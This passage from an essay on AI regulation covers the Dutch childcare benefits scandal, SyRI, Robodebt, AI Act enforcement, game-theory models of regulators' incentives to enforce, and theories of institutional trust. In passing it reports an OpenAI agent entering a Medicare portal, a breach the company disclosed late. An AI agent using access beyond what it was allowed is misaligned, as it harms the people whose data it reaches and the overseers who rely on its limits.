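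Several oversight bodies failed or were ignored. The national ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but he could not compel the tax administration to pay it. A lawyer inside the administration also warned that year that it had acted wrongly, but her superiors ignored her advice. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment for years, until October 2019.

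The parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws exposed the breaches by repeatedly obtaining documents that contradicted the official account. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021 and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

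These fines mostly moved money from one part of the state to another. The compensation matters more. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the total cost is billions of euros, though taxpayers pay it. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months after his cabinet resigned and stayed in office until 2024.

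SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate tool. Rules adopted in 2014 let public bodies combine data on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and a risk model would flag some people for fraud investigation. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The Council of State and the data protection authority had criticised the plan beforehand, but their advice was not binding.

Civil rights groups, later joined by a trade union, sued the Dutch government over SyRI in 2018. The government refused to reveal the risk model because it feared that fraudsters would adapt to it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. One of its main reasons was that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government did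 not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The claimants did not have to find a person whom SyRI had wrongly accused. The system's secrecy helped them win, although secrecy normally protects a deployer by making harm hard to prove. The ruling came less than two years after they sued and ended the system before anyone had shown large-scale harm. The argument would be harder to use against a private employer, because it relied on a human right that binds governments directly.

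### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation without machine learning, and a spreadsheet could have done its central calculation. The welfare agency took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. Under the scheme, the agency would assume she had earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and conclude that it had overpaid her. Officials had used averaging before, but under the scheme they applied it on a huge scale, removed most human checking, and left people to disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes years old.

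Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The two accounts are compatible, since not everyone paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, but it comes from a government whose opponents ran the scheme. The inquiry also linked Robodebt to several suicides.

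Some of the overseers had noticed the flaw early. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not call the scheme unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice they had received.

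Recipients organised online, journalists collected their stories, and legal aid lawyers looked for a case that would force a ruling. With the lawyers' help, Deanna Amato sued the government, which had taken her tax refund to pay a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. A class action was settled a year later. The Conversation reports that the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The government also cancelled the outstanding debts based on averaging.

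The settlement did not show who had known what, so a new government set up a Royal Commission in August 2022 with the power to compel testimony and documents. The commission issued 380 notices for information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act, and that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began.

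This evidence led to more compensation. After the report, the claimants appealed against the first settlement with new claims, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. RNZ (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims could register late for a share of the second settlement until May 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began.

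Officials faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct. It could not penalise those who had left the public service. A sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report had recommended that other bodies investigate particular people for possible civil or criminal action. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the investigations have ended and that the chapter is now public.

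### Enforcement under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to appoint authorities to supervise most deployers. Governments have done this in different ways, and often late. Denmark named its authorities by the deadline of August 2, 2025. Spain set up a dedicated agency, Italy chose its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland divided the work among existing regulators for different sectors. Finland's authorities got their powers in January 2026.

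An existing regulator knows the employers or banks it supervises, but may treat AI as a minor extra duty, as New York's department did. A new agency can hire specialists but has to learn how each sector works. The Act requires governments to give authorities adequate money and enough staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum number of staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it mainly supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models. A job applicant with a complaint about an employer's ranking tool would normally need to go to a national authority.

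On paper, the national authorities have strong powers. They can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not guarantee the complainant a decision.

Authorities have had little to enforce against deployers so far, because most of the duties are delayed until December 2027. Since August 2025 they have been able to impose fines for using banned systems, but by early December 2026 none appeared to have announced a fine against a deployer. The best-known European investigation of an AI system in 2026 was under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened that case against the social network X in January, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

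The Act may also do little to punish governments, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A country could exempt its tax administration from the fines that a private bank would face for the same conduct, though the authorities could still order a public body to stop using a system.

### Who discovered the breaches and who paid

| Case | Who exposed the problem | What produced a result | Outcome | Time taken |
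|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Researchers and the state's auditor | Audit of the city's enforcement | Promises to improve; no fine apparently announced | Over 3 years since enforcement began |
| iTutorGroup | Rejected applicant | Regulator's lawsuit | $365,000 for applicants | About 3 years after the rejection |
| Rite Aid | Journalists | FTC charges | Five-year ban; deletion of data and algorithms | 11 years after first use |
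| Clearview in the EU | Journalists | GDPR decisions | Fines apparently unpaid | First fine 2 years after exposure |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, a lawyer, journalists, two MPs | Parliamentary inquiry | Cabinet resigned; at least €30,000 per victim | 7 years after the model's introduction |
| SyRI | Civil rights groups | Court ruling | System ended | Under 2 years after the lawsuit |
| Robodebt | Recipients, lawyers, journalists | Court case, then Royal Commission | A$2.4 billion in repayments and compensation | 4 years to the ruling, 8 to the report |

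The regulator responsible for the deployer does not seem to have found the problem first in any of these cases. Regulators mattered later because, unlike journalists and campaigners, they could demand evidence and impose penalties. Outsiders and official bodies therefore depended on each other. The Dutch ombudsman's case shows that an official finding may have limited effect if nobody has to act on it, and the Rite Aid case shows how long a practice can continue before anyone outside the company looks into it.

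These cases are a biased sample because they are well known as scandals, lawsuits or test cases, which outsiders often start. When a regulator finds a fault during a routine inspection and gets it corrected, the case may never make the news. The 16 organisations that made commitments to the ICO about automated hiring attracted far less attention than Robodebt, although regulators may settle many more problems that way. Companies also report some breaches themselves, as OpenAI belatedly did after its agent entered the Medicare portal. Nobody can count the breaches that remain hidden. The cases therefore can't show what share of breaches regulators detect, or how often employers comply because they fear detection.

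The penalties fell mainly on organisations, and taxpayers paid when the organisation was a public body. Individual officials and managers rarely paid anything. Whether victims got money depended more on the kind of proceeding than on the size of the fine. Dutch parents and Robodebt victims received compensation through political decisions and a class action, and the iTutorGroup applicants received it through a settlement. If Clearview paid its European fines, the money would go to governments rather than victims.

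Most of the people who exposed these systems had something visible to complain about. A Robodebt recipient got a demand for money, a Dutch parent lost a benefit, and a Rite Aid customer had an employee following her around the store. But an applicant who gets a low score from a ranking tool receives a standard rejection letter, which looks the same whether or not the score was fair.

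## What gives regulators a reason to enforce

A regulator that enforces a rule pays for investigators, lawyers and sometimes years in court, and the people it protects may never hear about its work. This may be one reason outsiders so often find breaches first. Several groups of researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what would make enforcement worthwhile for a regulator.

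### Users, companies and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model a game played by populations of users, companies that develop AI, and regulators. Each round brings together one member of each population. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, which here means adopting it. The company decides whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them.

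| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of users who trust and adopt AI |
| y | Share of companies that comply |
| z | Share of regulators that enforce |
| b_U | User's benefit from a safe system |
| ε | Fraction of that benefit the user gets from an unsafe system; negative if it does net harm |
| b_P | Company's income when a user adopts its system |
| c_P | Company's cost of complying |
| u | Penalty for a company caught breaking the rules |
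| b_R | Regulator's income when a user adopts a system |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing |
| v | Regulator's extra cost of punishing a company |
| b_fo | Regulator's reward for catching a breach |

Players in the game copy others who are doing better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. From time to time, one member of a population compares their payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of another member chosen at random, and copies that member's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). Here β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half. With β = 0.1, the value in the paper's simulations, it rises to about 60% if the other member is ahead by 4. A strategy that earns more than its alternative therefore tends to spread, so the model's predictions depend mainly on which strategy has the higher payoff.

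A company that complies always pays c_P. A company that doesn't comply saves this money but pays the penalty u if it meets both a user who adopts its system and a regulator that enforces, which happens with probability x·z. Sales make no difference to the comparison, because users in this version can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones and buy both. Compliance therefore pays when

u·x·z > c_P.

Suppose compliance costs 1 and 80% of users adopt AI. If the share of regulators who enforce, z, is only 10%, the penalty, u, must exceed 1 / (0.8 × 0.1) = 12.5. The threshold falls to 2.5 if half of them enforce, and no penalty is large enough if none do. The maximum fines in the EU's AI Act are values of u, and we can infer little about deterrence from them without knowing z.

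A user gains from adopting AI when y + ε(1 − y) is positive. This is always true if even unsafe AI is of some use (ε > 0). If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −1), the user gains only when more than half of companies comply.

The regulator has the least reason to do its part. If it enforces, it always pays c_R, and it also pays v when a user has adopted a system from a company that broke the rules. It receives b_R whenever a user adopts AI, whether or not it enforces, so this income cancels out. Its gain from enforcing is

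−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Enforcement dies out, and companies then stop complying. What happens next depends on how harmful unsafe AI is to its users. If it still has some benefit, everyone adopts unsafe systems, and if it does net harm, nobody adopts anything. Raising the penalty changes neither outcome.

This result follows from the assumption that enforcing only costs the regulator money, so it can't show that real regulators behave this way. It is more useful as a starting point for asking what would have to change to give regulators a reason to enforce.

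### Rewards for catching breaches

One remedy is for the government to pay regulators b_fo for each breach they catch. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

This can be positive only while there are enough breaches to catch. In one set of simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set c_R at 0.5 and b_fo − v at 1.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators are then better off enforcing only while more than a third of companies are breaking the rules. With their values for companies (u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5), companies are better off complying only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This produces a cycle in which regulators start enforcing, companies start complying, regulators find too few breaches and stop, and companies go back to breaking the rules.

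Larger fines don't solve this problem in the model, because they reduce the enforcement needed to make companies comply without increasing compliance. If the penalty doubles to 3, companies comply as long as a sixth of regulators enforce, but regulators still have no reason to enforce once two-thirds of companies comply. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) relates a similar result to the "paradox of penalties" in older work on inspections. It cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded more strongly than predicted. Fines therefore probably do more good in practice than in the model.

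Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, studied the same problem for private regulators that compete for business under government licence, much as they would under the FRONTIER Act. They assume companies can see how thorough a regulator is before deciding whether to take risks. Suppose a thorough regulator spends 1, a careless one spends nothing and detects nothing, and the government pays 1.2 for each breach caught. Companies behave well under the thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and loses 1. The careless regulator breaks even, so regulators learn to be careless.

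Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator the 1.2 and taking it back from any that misses a breach. The thorough regulator then makes 0.2, while the careless one loses its payment and still earns nothing. This works because it rewards regulators for deterring breaches, even though deterrence leaves few breaches to count. Bova and colleagues warn against very generous payments, which would encourage strict regulation even where the risks are low.

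The difficulty is that somebody has to find the breaches that the regulator missed. The New York State Comptroller did this for New York City's hiring law, but doesn't set the budget of the department that missed them. A government that could reliably detect missed breaches would also need the regulator less, although it could check a small sample of companies rather than all of them.

### Trust that depends on the regulator

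The other remedy in *Trust AI Regulation?* comes from users. Under conditional trust, they adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that fails to enforce now loses its income from adoption, so b_R no longer cancels out. Its gain from enforcing is

−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y),

where x is now the share of users who trust conditionally, and the rest never adopt. Suppose enforcing costs 0.5, adoption brings in 1, punishing a company costs 0.4, there is no reward for catching breaches, and half of companies comply. The gain is −0.5 + x − 0.4 × 0.5x, or −0.5 + 0.8x. Enforcement pays only when x exceeds 0.625, so more than five-eighths of the public must be willing to adopt AI under a good regulator and to refuse it under a bad one.

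Unlike the reward for catching breaches, this incentive does not disappear when companies comply. If all of them do, the gain from enforcing is −0.5 + x, which is positive when more than half of users trust conditionally. Knowles and Richards argue that trust depends on visible enforcement. In the game, enforcement may in turn depend on trust that people are prepared to withdraw.

Conditional trust alone doesn't give regulators a reason to enforce when enforcement is too expensive. In another set of simulations, enforcing costs the regulator 5 and adoption brings it only 4. Without a large reward for catching breaches, the regulator would lose money by enforcing even if every user trusted conditionally and every company complied. Alalawi and colleagues think such costs are plausible for the most advanced AI systems, because testing them takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. They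 recommend that governments build their own expertise and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

Users must also know which regulators are good. Alalawi and colleagues assume that a regulator's reputation is accurate and public before anyone decides. In practice, a regulator that rarely looks for breaches will report few, and the public could easily mistake the low number for success.

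### Checking by users and journalists

In later models, people have to find things out for themselves instead of relying on a ready-made reputation. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, criticise earlier work for equating trust with adoption. They define trust as checking less often, and let users deal with the same company repeatedly. A cautious user checks every time, while a trusting user checks only occasionally once the company has behaved well for several rounds in a row. In a ten-round game where trust begins after three good rounds and the user then checks a quarter of the time, a trusting user checks a safe company less than half as often as a cautious one.

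Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes:

- Companies provide unsafe AI and nobody adopts it. This can last if unsafe AI does users net harm.
- Companies provide unsafe AI and people adopt it anyway. This can last if unsafe AI still has some benefit and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Companies provide safe AI and people adopt it. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

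The third outcome is stable even if users have stopped checking, but only because the model has no regulators who could choose not to enforce. It applies the penalty automatically whenever a user adopts an unsafe system without checking. Checking matters more when penalties are weak. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, yet companies soon complied if the cost of checking was low. At a higher cost, compliance rose and fell in cycles. At a still higher cost, users stopped checking, companies took advantage, and users eventually gave up on AI.

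Few job applicants could check a ranking tool at any price, so someone else would have to do it for them. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators to the game. These can investigate before advising users, or save the expense and guess. Investigating pays when

(share of users who follow the advice) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + loss for being wrong)

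exceeds the cost of the investigation. Suppose everyone follows the advice, half of guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess costs a commentator 1 in lost reputation. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile for almost any reward. One that costs 5 needs a reward above 9.

Regulators' reasons to enforce also depend on whom journalists investigate. In the model, if journalists report accurately on companies, users avoid unsafe systems and companies comply, but regulators stop enforcing because they have little to add. If journalists report on regulators instead, regulators have to enforce to keep the public's trust, and the usual result is that companies comply, regulators enforce and users adopt AI. For a product that people can refuse, reports on companies may be enough. The Dutch parents and Robodebt recipients couldn't refuse, and press coverage helped them mainly by pushing courts,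 ministers and official inquiries to act.

### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had the large language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the roles of user, developer and regulator, using prompts that described the roles and payoffs. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral Large, it mostly led to no trust, no compliance and no enforcement.

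Over ten rounds the pattern changed. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began by cooperating but cooperated less as the game went on, while those played by Mistral mostly trusted and complied. When the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, such as "risk-taking" or "strict", games with either model usually ended with no trust and no compliance. In Balabanova and colleagues' own game with the same two models, regulators mostly chose not to enforce even when journalists were investigating them, contrary to the theory.

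These experiments are weak evidence about human regulators. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language model strongly affects the results, and the two models they used are now old. No one seems to have tested the underlying theory on real regulators either. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, lists as open questions how public scandals change developers' incentives and which institutions best align companies' goals with public safety.

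### People who cannot refuse

Users in all these games can opt out, but people subject to a deployer's AI often can't. There are two ways to fit the hiring case into the three-player game, and neither works well.

If the employer is the user, the applicant is not a player in the game. A biased ranking tool may still save the employer time, so ε is positive for the employer even if the tool harms applicants. The model then predicts that employers will adopt unsafe tools whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

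If the employer is instead the company that must comply, the applicant is a user who has to accept the system, so x is always 1. This slightly helps deterrence. With a compliance cost of 1 and 10% of regulators enforcing, the penalty must exceed 10 rather than 12.5. But it removes the benefit of conditional trust, because the regulator no longer loses income when it fails to enforce. With the same numbers as before, its gain from enforcing falls back to −0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.7, so it again loses by enforcing.

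Votes, complaints or lawsuits could replace refusal if they penalized the regulator for inaction. In this example, a regulator that did nothing would have to expect a loss of more than 0.7, perhaps through a smaller budget or the dismissal of its head. If the public noticed only one failure in ten, the loss would have to exceed 7 each time it noticed one.

Votes seem the weakest substitute, because elections are infrequent and voters choose between parties on many issues at once. The Dutch prime minister won the next election even after the childcare benefits scandal.

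Complaints make enforcement cheaper by helping the regulator find violations, but the regulator can ignore them unless someone can make it respond. Under the EU's GDPR, people can take a supervisory authority to court if it fails to handle their complaint or doesn't update them on it within three months. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach need not always impose a fine or other corrective measure. A complainant can therefore force the authority to examine the case but not to punish anyone.

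People can sue a deployer without the regulator's involvement. Suppose compliance costs an employer 1, the fine is 5 and 10% of regulators enforce. The expected fine is 0.5, so lawsuits must add another 0.5 to match the cost of compliance. If one breach in 50 leads to a successful claim, that requires damages of 25. Large class actions such as Mobley's might reach that level, but a single applicant's claim probably wouldn't. Lawsuits can replace some of the penalty, but they do little to change the regulator's incentives, and they still depend on someone discovering the breach.

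### Rules for providers and deployers

In the games described so far, the company is a developer deciding whether to build a safe product, and there is no separate deployer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, come closer to modelling one by distinguishing the creator of a general-purpose AI system from a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

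A simple case of their model shows how. Suppose the creator and the specialist each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. The creator can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and its profit rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The specialist earns 1.8 and spends 1.62, so it still makes a profit of 0.18 and stays in business. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

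In some of the paper's examples, setting standards for both companies avoids this problem and makes both better off. This supports giving duties to providers as well as deployers, as the AI Act does. But the result depends on customers paying more for safety. An employer may not pay more for a tool that treats applicants fairly, and a provider that already invests nothing in fairness can't cut back. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies meet the standards because penalties are strict, so their model can't show what happens when nobody enforces the standards.

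### Funding and capture

Conditional trust works only if the regulator's income depends on adoption. Balabanova and colleagues suggest that this could happen if AI sales were taxed, or if governments spent more on regulation as more people used AI. Few of the regulators that oversee deployers are funded this way. In the United States, the FTC gets its money from Congress and from fees companies pay to report planned mergers. Britain's ICO relies mainly on annual fees from organisations that handle personal data. These fees depend on each organisation's size and turnover, so a collapse in public trust in hiring tools would barely affect the ICO's income.

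Regulators could have a more direct interest in fining companies if they kept the money. Since 2022, the ICO has been able to keep up to £7.5 million a year from fines, but only to cover its legal costs. This lowers c_R without paying the ICO a bounty, which seems sensible given how bounties perform in the models. New York's consumer department at first had to enforce the city's hiring law without extra money.

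Medicines regulation is closer to the models. The US Food and Drug Administration gets almost half its budget from industry, largely through fees for reviewing and monitoring products. Such fees give a regulator a reason to want more products to review, but not necessarily a reason to catch unsafe ones. In the game, the first gives rise to the second only if users would refuse unsafe products.

Real regulators do enforce the law, even when their income doesn't depend on it. The FTC acted against Rite Aid, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration. Officials may care about their legal duties, their careers or the people they protect, and a new head can change an agency's priorities without a change in the law. The models leave out these motives, so they describe the pressures on a regulator better than they predict what it will do.

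Companies can add to those pressures. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI. Officials who lack expertise ask for help from the companies that have it, and those companies have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, points out that this needn't involve corruption.

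Some evidence suggests that companies influence regulators in this way. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined comments on more than 30 American federal rules and found that comments from businesses influenced the final text, while comments from others did not. On AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for industry to gain influence, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These interviews record experts' beliefs, which are weaker evidence than a study of actual decisions.

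Even a little regulatory capture could cancel the incentive to enforce that conditional trust creates. In the earlier example, the gain from enforcing was −0.5 + 0.8x. Suppose an official who enforces the rules gives up the chance of a well-paid job in the industry, which lowers the gain by 0.3. The gain is then −0.8 + 0.8x, which is never positive, even if every user trusts conditionally.

Private regulators have this problem too, since they may depend on the companies they examine for their next contract. Individual employers that deploy AI are numerous and mostly know little about it, so the danger probably comes more from their trade associations and the few vendors that supply many of them.

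## How oversight could produce public trust

Even if a regulator has good reason to enforce the law and does so, most people will never deal with it, read its decisions or know who runs it. Its work can affect public trust in AI only if people are able to trust a system of rules and officials they know very little about.

In *Trust and Power*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of coping with complexity. Nobody can prepare for everything other people might do, so people act as if most of the bad possibilities will not happen. Villagers can base this trust on what they know of their neighbours, but people in a large society depend on too many strangers to do that, so they have to rely heavily on trust in systems. When a shopkeeper accepts a banknote from a stranger, the stranger's character hardly matters because she expects other people to accept the note from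 her.

In 1985 the American sociologists David Lewis and Andrew Weigert described system trust as trust in bureaucratic sanctions and safeguards, especially the legal system. Someone with system trust assumes that the system has ways of checking the organisations she depends on, so she does not check each one herself.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens tried to explain where this assumption comes from. People rarely see a whole system, but they meet its representatives at what he called access points. For example, a doctor's conduct affects how far a patient who knows no medicine trusts the medical profession. Giddens called such conduct "facework", a term Erving Goffman had used in 1955 for the way people keep their behaviour consistent with the image they present. Kroeger (2017), in *Facework*, found that later writers had confused the two meanings, and proposed a formal definition.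 On his account, representatives do facework when outsiders see them use a system's rules and powers in ways that signal that the system deserves trust. A food safety inspector does facework when she closes a dirty restaurant and pins a notice to the door. Passers-by learn that there is a rule, that inspectors check whether restaurants follow it, and that they can close those that don't.

### Why people can't judge each system

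Knowles and Richards use this sociology to replace the model of workplace trust that Roger Mayer and two colleagues set out in 1995, which is based on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ehsan Toreini and colleagues adapted Mayer's model to AI in 2020 and included predictability. In their version, people revise their beliefs about a system as they watch how it behaves.

The rejected job applicant can't form such beliefs about a ranking tool she has never heard of, but the model fits her case poorly even if she knows about the tool. She can't learn from a rejection letter whether the tool works, so experience can't correct her beliefs. She would also have to form separate beliefs about every system that affects her. The model's notion of risk fits badly too. A worker can weigh the risk of relying on a colleague for one task, but the applicant can't refuse to be ranked, whatever she decides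 about the tool. Whether employers should let software rank people is also partly a moral question about what kind of society she wants.

These points count against applying the model to individual AI systems, but it may still work for regulators. An applicant can sensibly ask whether a regulator is competent, cares about people like her and acts honestly. Toreini and colleagues also included "structural assurances", such as contracts and regulations, in the background that makes trust easier. Knowles and Richards make this background the main object of trust.

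### Meanings, norms and power

They call this object "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the resources for enforcing them, rather than the companies that make or use AI. They divide it into the three elements that Giddens called signification, legitimation and domination.

Signification is the set of shared meanings that lets people read signs. In a hospital, a white coat identifies a doctor. Suppose the employer's job advert carries a seal saying that an independent auditor has checked its ranking tool for bias. The seal is useful only if people know what the auditor checked and what would have counted as failure. New York's bias audit has no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men could truthfully display such a seal. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) also point out in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* that lay ideas of fairness don't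 always match the statistical ones. An applicant may think it unfair to lose points for a career break even if men and women are selected at the same rate.

An institution reinforces the norms and values that make up legitimation by visibly punishing people who break them. If the law forbids discriminatory ranking of job applicants but no employer is ever punished for it, people will conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. New York City's hiring law has this problem, since the city has apparently announced no fines under it.

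Domination here means power, which Giddens divided into control over material things and authority over people. A regulator needs both the staff and equipment to test the ranking tool and the authority to make the employer stop using it. Knowles and Richards add that people trust power more when the system limits it than when they have to hope that officials are kind.

The three elements depend on each other. A regulator will seem arbitrary if it can impose large fines but can't say what it means by fairness, and ineffective if it has a clear standard but no right to inspect. The model also makes everyone in the industry depend on everyone else. Because people's trust is in the system, they may see a scandal at one employer as a failure to regulate all of them. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger note that institutional trust can be less stable than trust between people.

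The representatives whose conduct matters include companies that develop or use AI, their staff, legislators and regulators. Knowles and Richards give these examples of what they should and shouldn't do:

| Element | Conduct that builds trust | Conduct that erodes trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signification | Explaining what "trustworthy" means and how it relates to public concerns | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; pointing to inconsistent interpretations of fairness |
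| Legitimation | Publicising good AI and the removal of bad AI; displaying certificates and explaining how rigorous they are | Hiding untrustworthy AI; letting each organisation certify itself in its own way |
| Domination | Stressing that people control AI; referring to documentation and outside audits | Making grand promises about future AI; explaining to the public how systems work |

Explanations appear in the last column because they may imply that people have to judge systems for themselves. Representatives can also send signals by accident. When members of the US Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive in 2018, some seemed to know little about technology, which gave viewers a reason to doubt that they could regulate it. Knowles and Richards think that stories about machines escaping control had already made people wary, and that companies made this worse by advertising AI as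 something like magic.

Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether any of this conduct has the effect they expect. Some of it could raise or lower trust. If a regulator announces that it has stopped an employer from using a biased tool, one reader may conclude that officials are watching and another that biased tools are everywhere. The advice about fairness is more troubling, because experts disagree about how to define fairness, and an official who avoided the subject to keep people's trust would be keeping it by leaving out something true.

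### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should try to deserve trust and give people good evidence for deciding where to place it. She considers more trust the wrong aim, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. Facework looks risky on this view, because a regulator with a good press office might raise trust without enforcing anything.

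Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, describe one way oversight could produce public trust. People tend to trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved in its decisions, even if that human has little or no effect on the result. An employer could reassure applicants by promising that a recruiter reviews every score, while giving the recruiter only ten seconds for each one.

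Knowles and Richards anticipate the objection, arguing that anyone who seeks to earn trust has to become more trustworthy in the process. This is right only if the public can tell real enforcement from a show of it, since otherwise the show could earn the same trust with less effort. Visible enforcement would therefore have to include things an outsider can verify, such as published decisions that name the employer, give reasons and record whether it paid the fine. On this reading, O'Neill's position is close to theirs. According to Laux and colleagues, she too thinks that people who can't assess all the evidence must trust the mechanisms that hold others to account.

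Becoming more open sometimes makes people less trusting. Britain began to require annual reports to parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, partly to show that scientists had nothing to hide. Laux and colleagues, citing O'Neill, report that this seems only to have increased mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. A regulator that published every failed inspection of a hiring tool might get the same reaction. It should probably publish them anyway, because applicants could use the information, but a fall in trust wouldn't then prove that the regulator had done a bad job.

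With the AI Act, the European Commission wanted both to reduce AI's risks and to make people trust AI enough to use it. Laux and colleagues argue that its 2021 proposal conflated these aims by treating a system as trustworthy if its risks were "acceptable". They object that the provider usually makes this judgement. The ranking tool's provider could decide that a remaining gap between men's and women's scores was acceptable without asking any applicants, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer. They also object that the proposal relied heavily on an assessment before sale. In their view, an organisation has to keep earning the description "trustworthy" through later checks, communication and accountability.

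It's also unclear whether acceptable risk would produce trust. Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a technology tend to find its risks more acceptable, but they don't establish which causes which. If trust comes first, people would have to trust the AI Act and its authorities before the Act could reassure them about AI. If acceptance comes first, people's general attitude to AI may matter more than anything a regulator does.

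The final Act addresses some of these criticisms, since it requires deployers to inform affected people and lets anyone complain to an authority. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (2024) views the Act's whole approach more favourably. It describes the risk classes as a way to assign proxies for trustworthiness, such as the CE mark that high-risk systems must carry. People can then rely on the mark and leave technical judgement to experts, while human regulators oversee the certification process.

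This is close to what Knowles and Richards want from signification, and most people buy a toaster this way. It works less well for the ranking tool, because the provider can assess its own tool and attach the mark, and the employer will see it. The applicant won't know about the mark unless someone tells her, and even then she would be trusting the provider's word and the chance that an authority will check it.

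### Audits as ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, gives a reason to doubt that outside audits are better than a provider's word. The book examined how auditing had spread from company accounts to much of British public life. Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's internal controls rather than the work it does. These audits can become rituals that comfort outsiders without telling them much. Organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and when an audit misses a disaster, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

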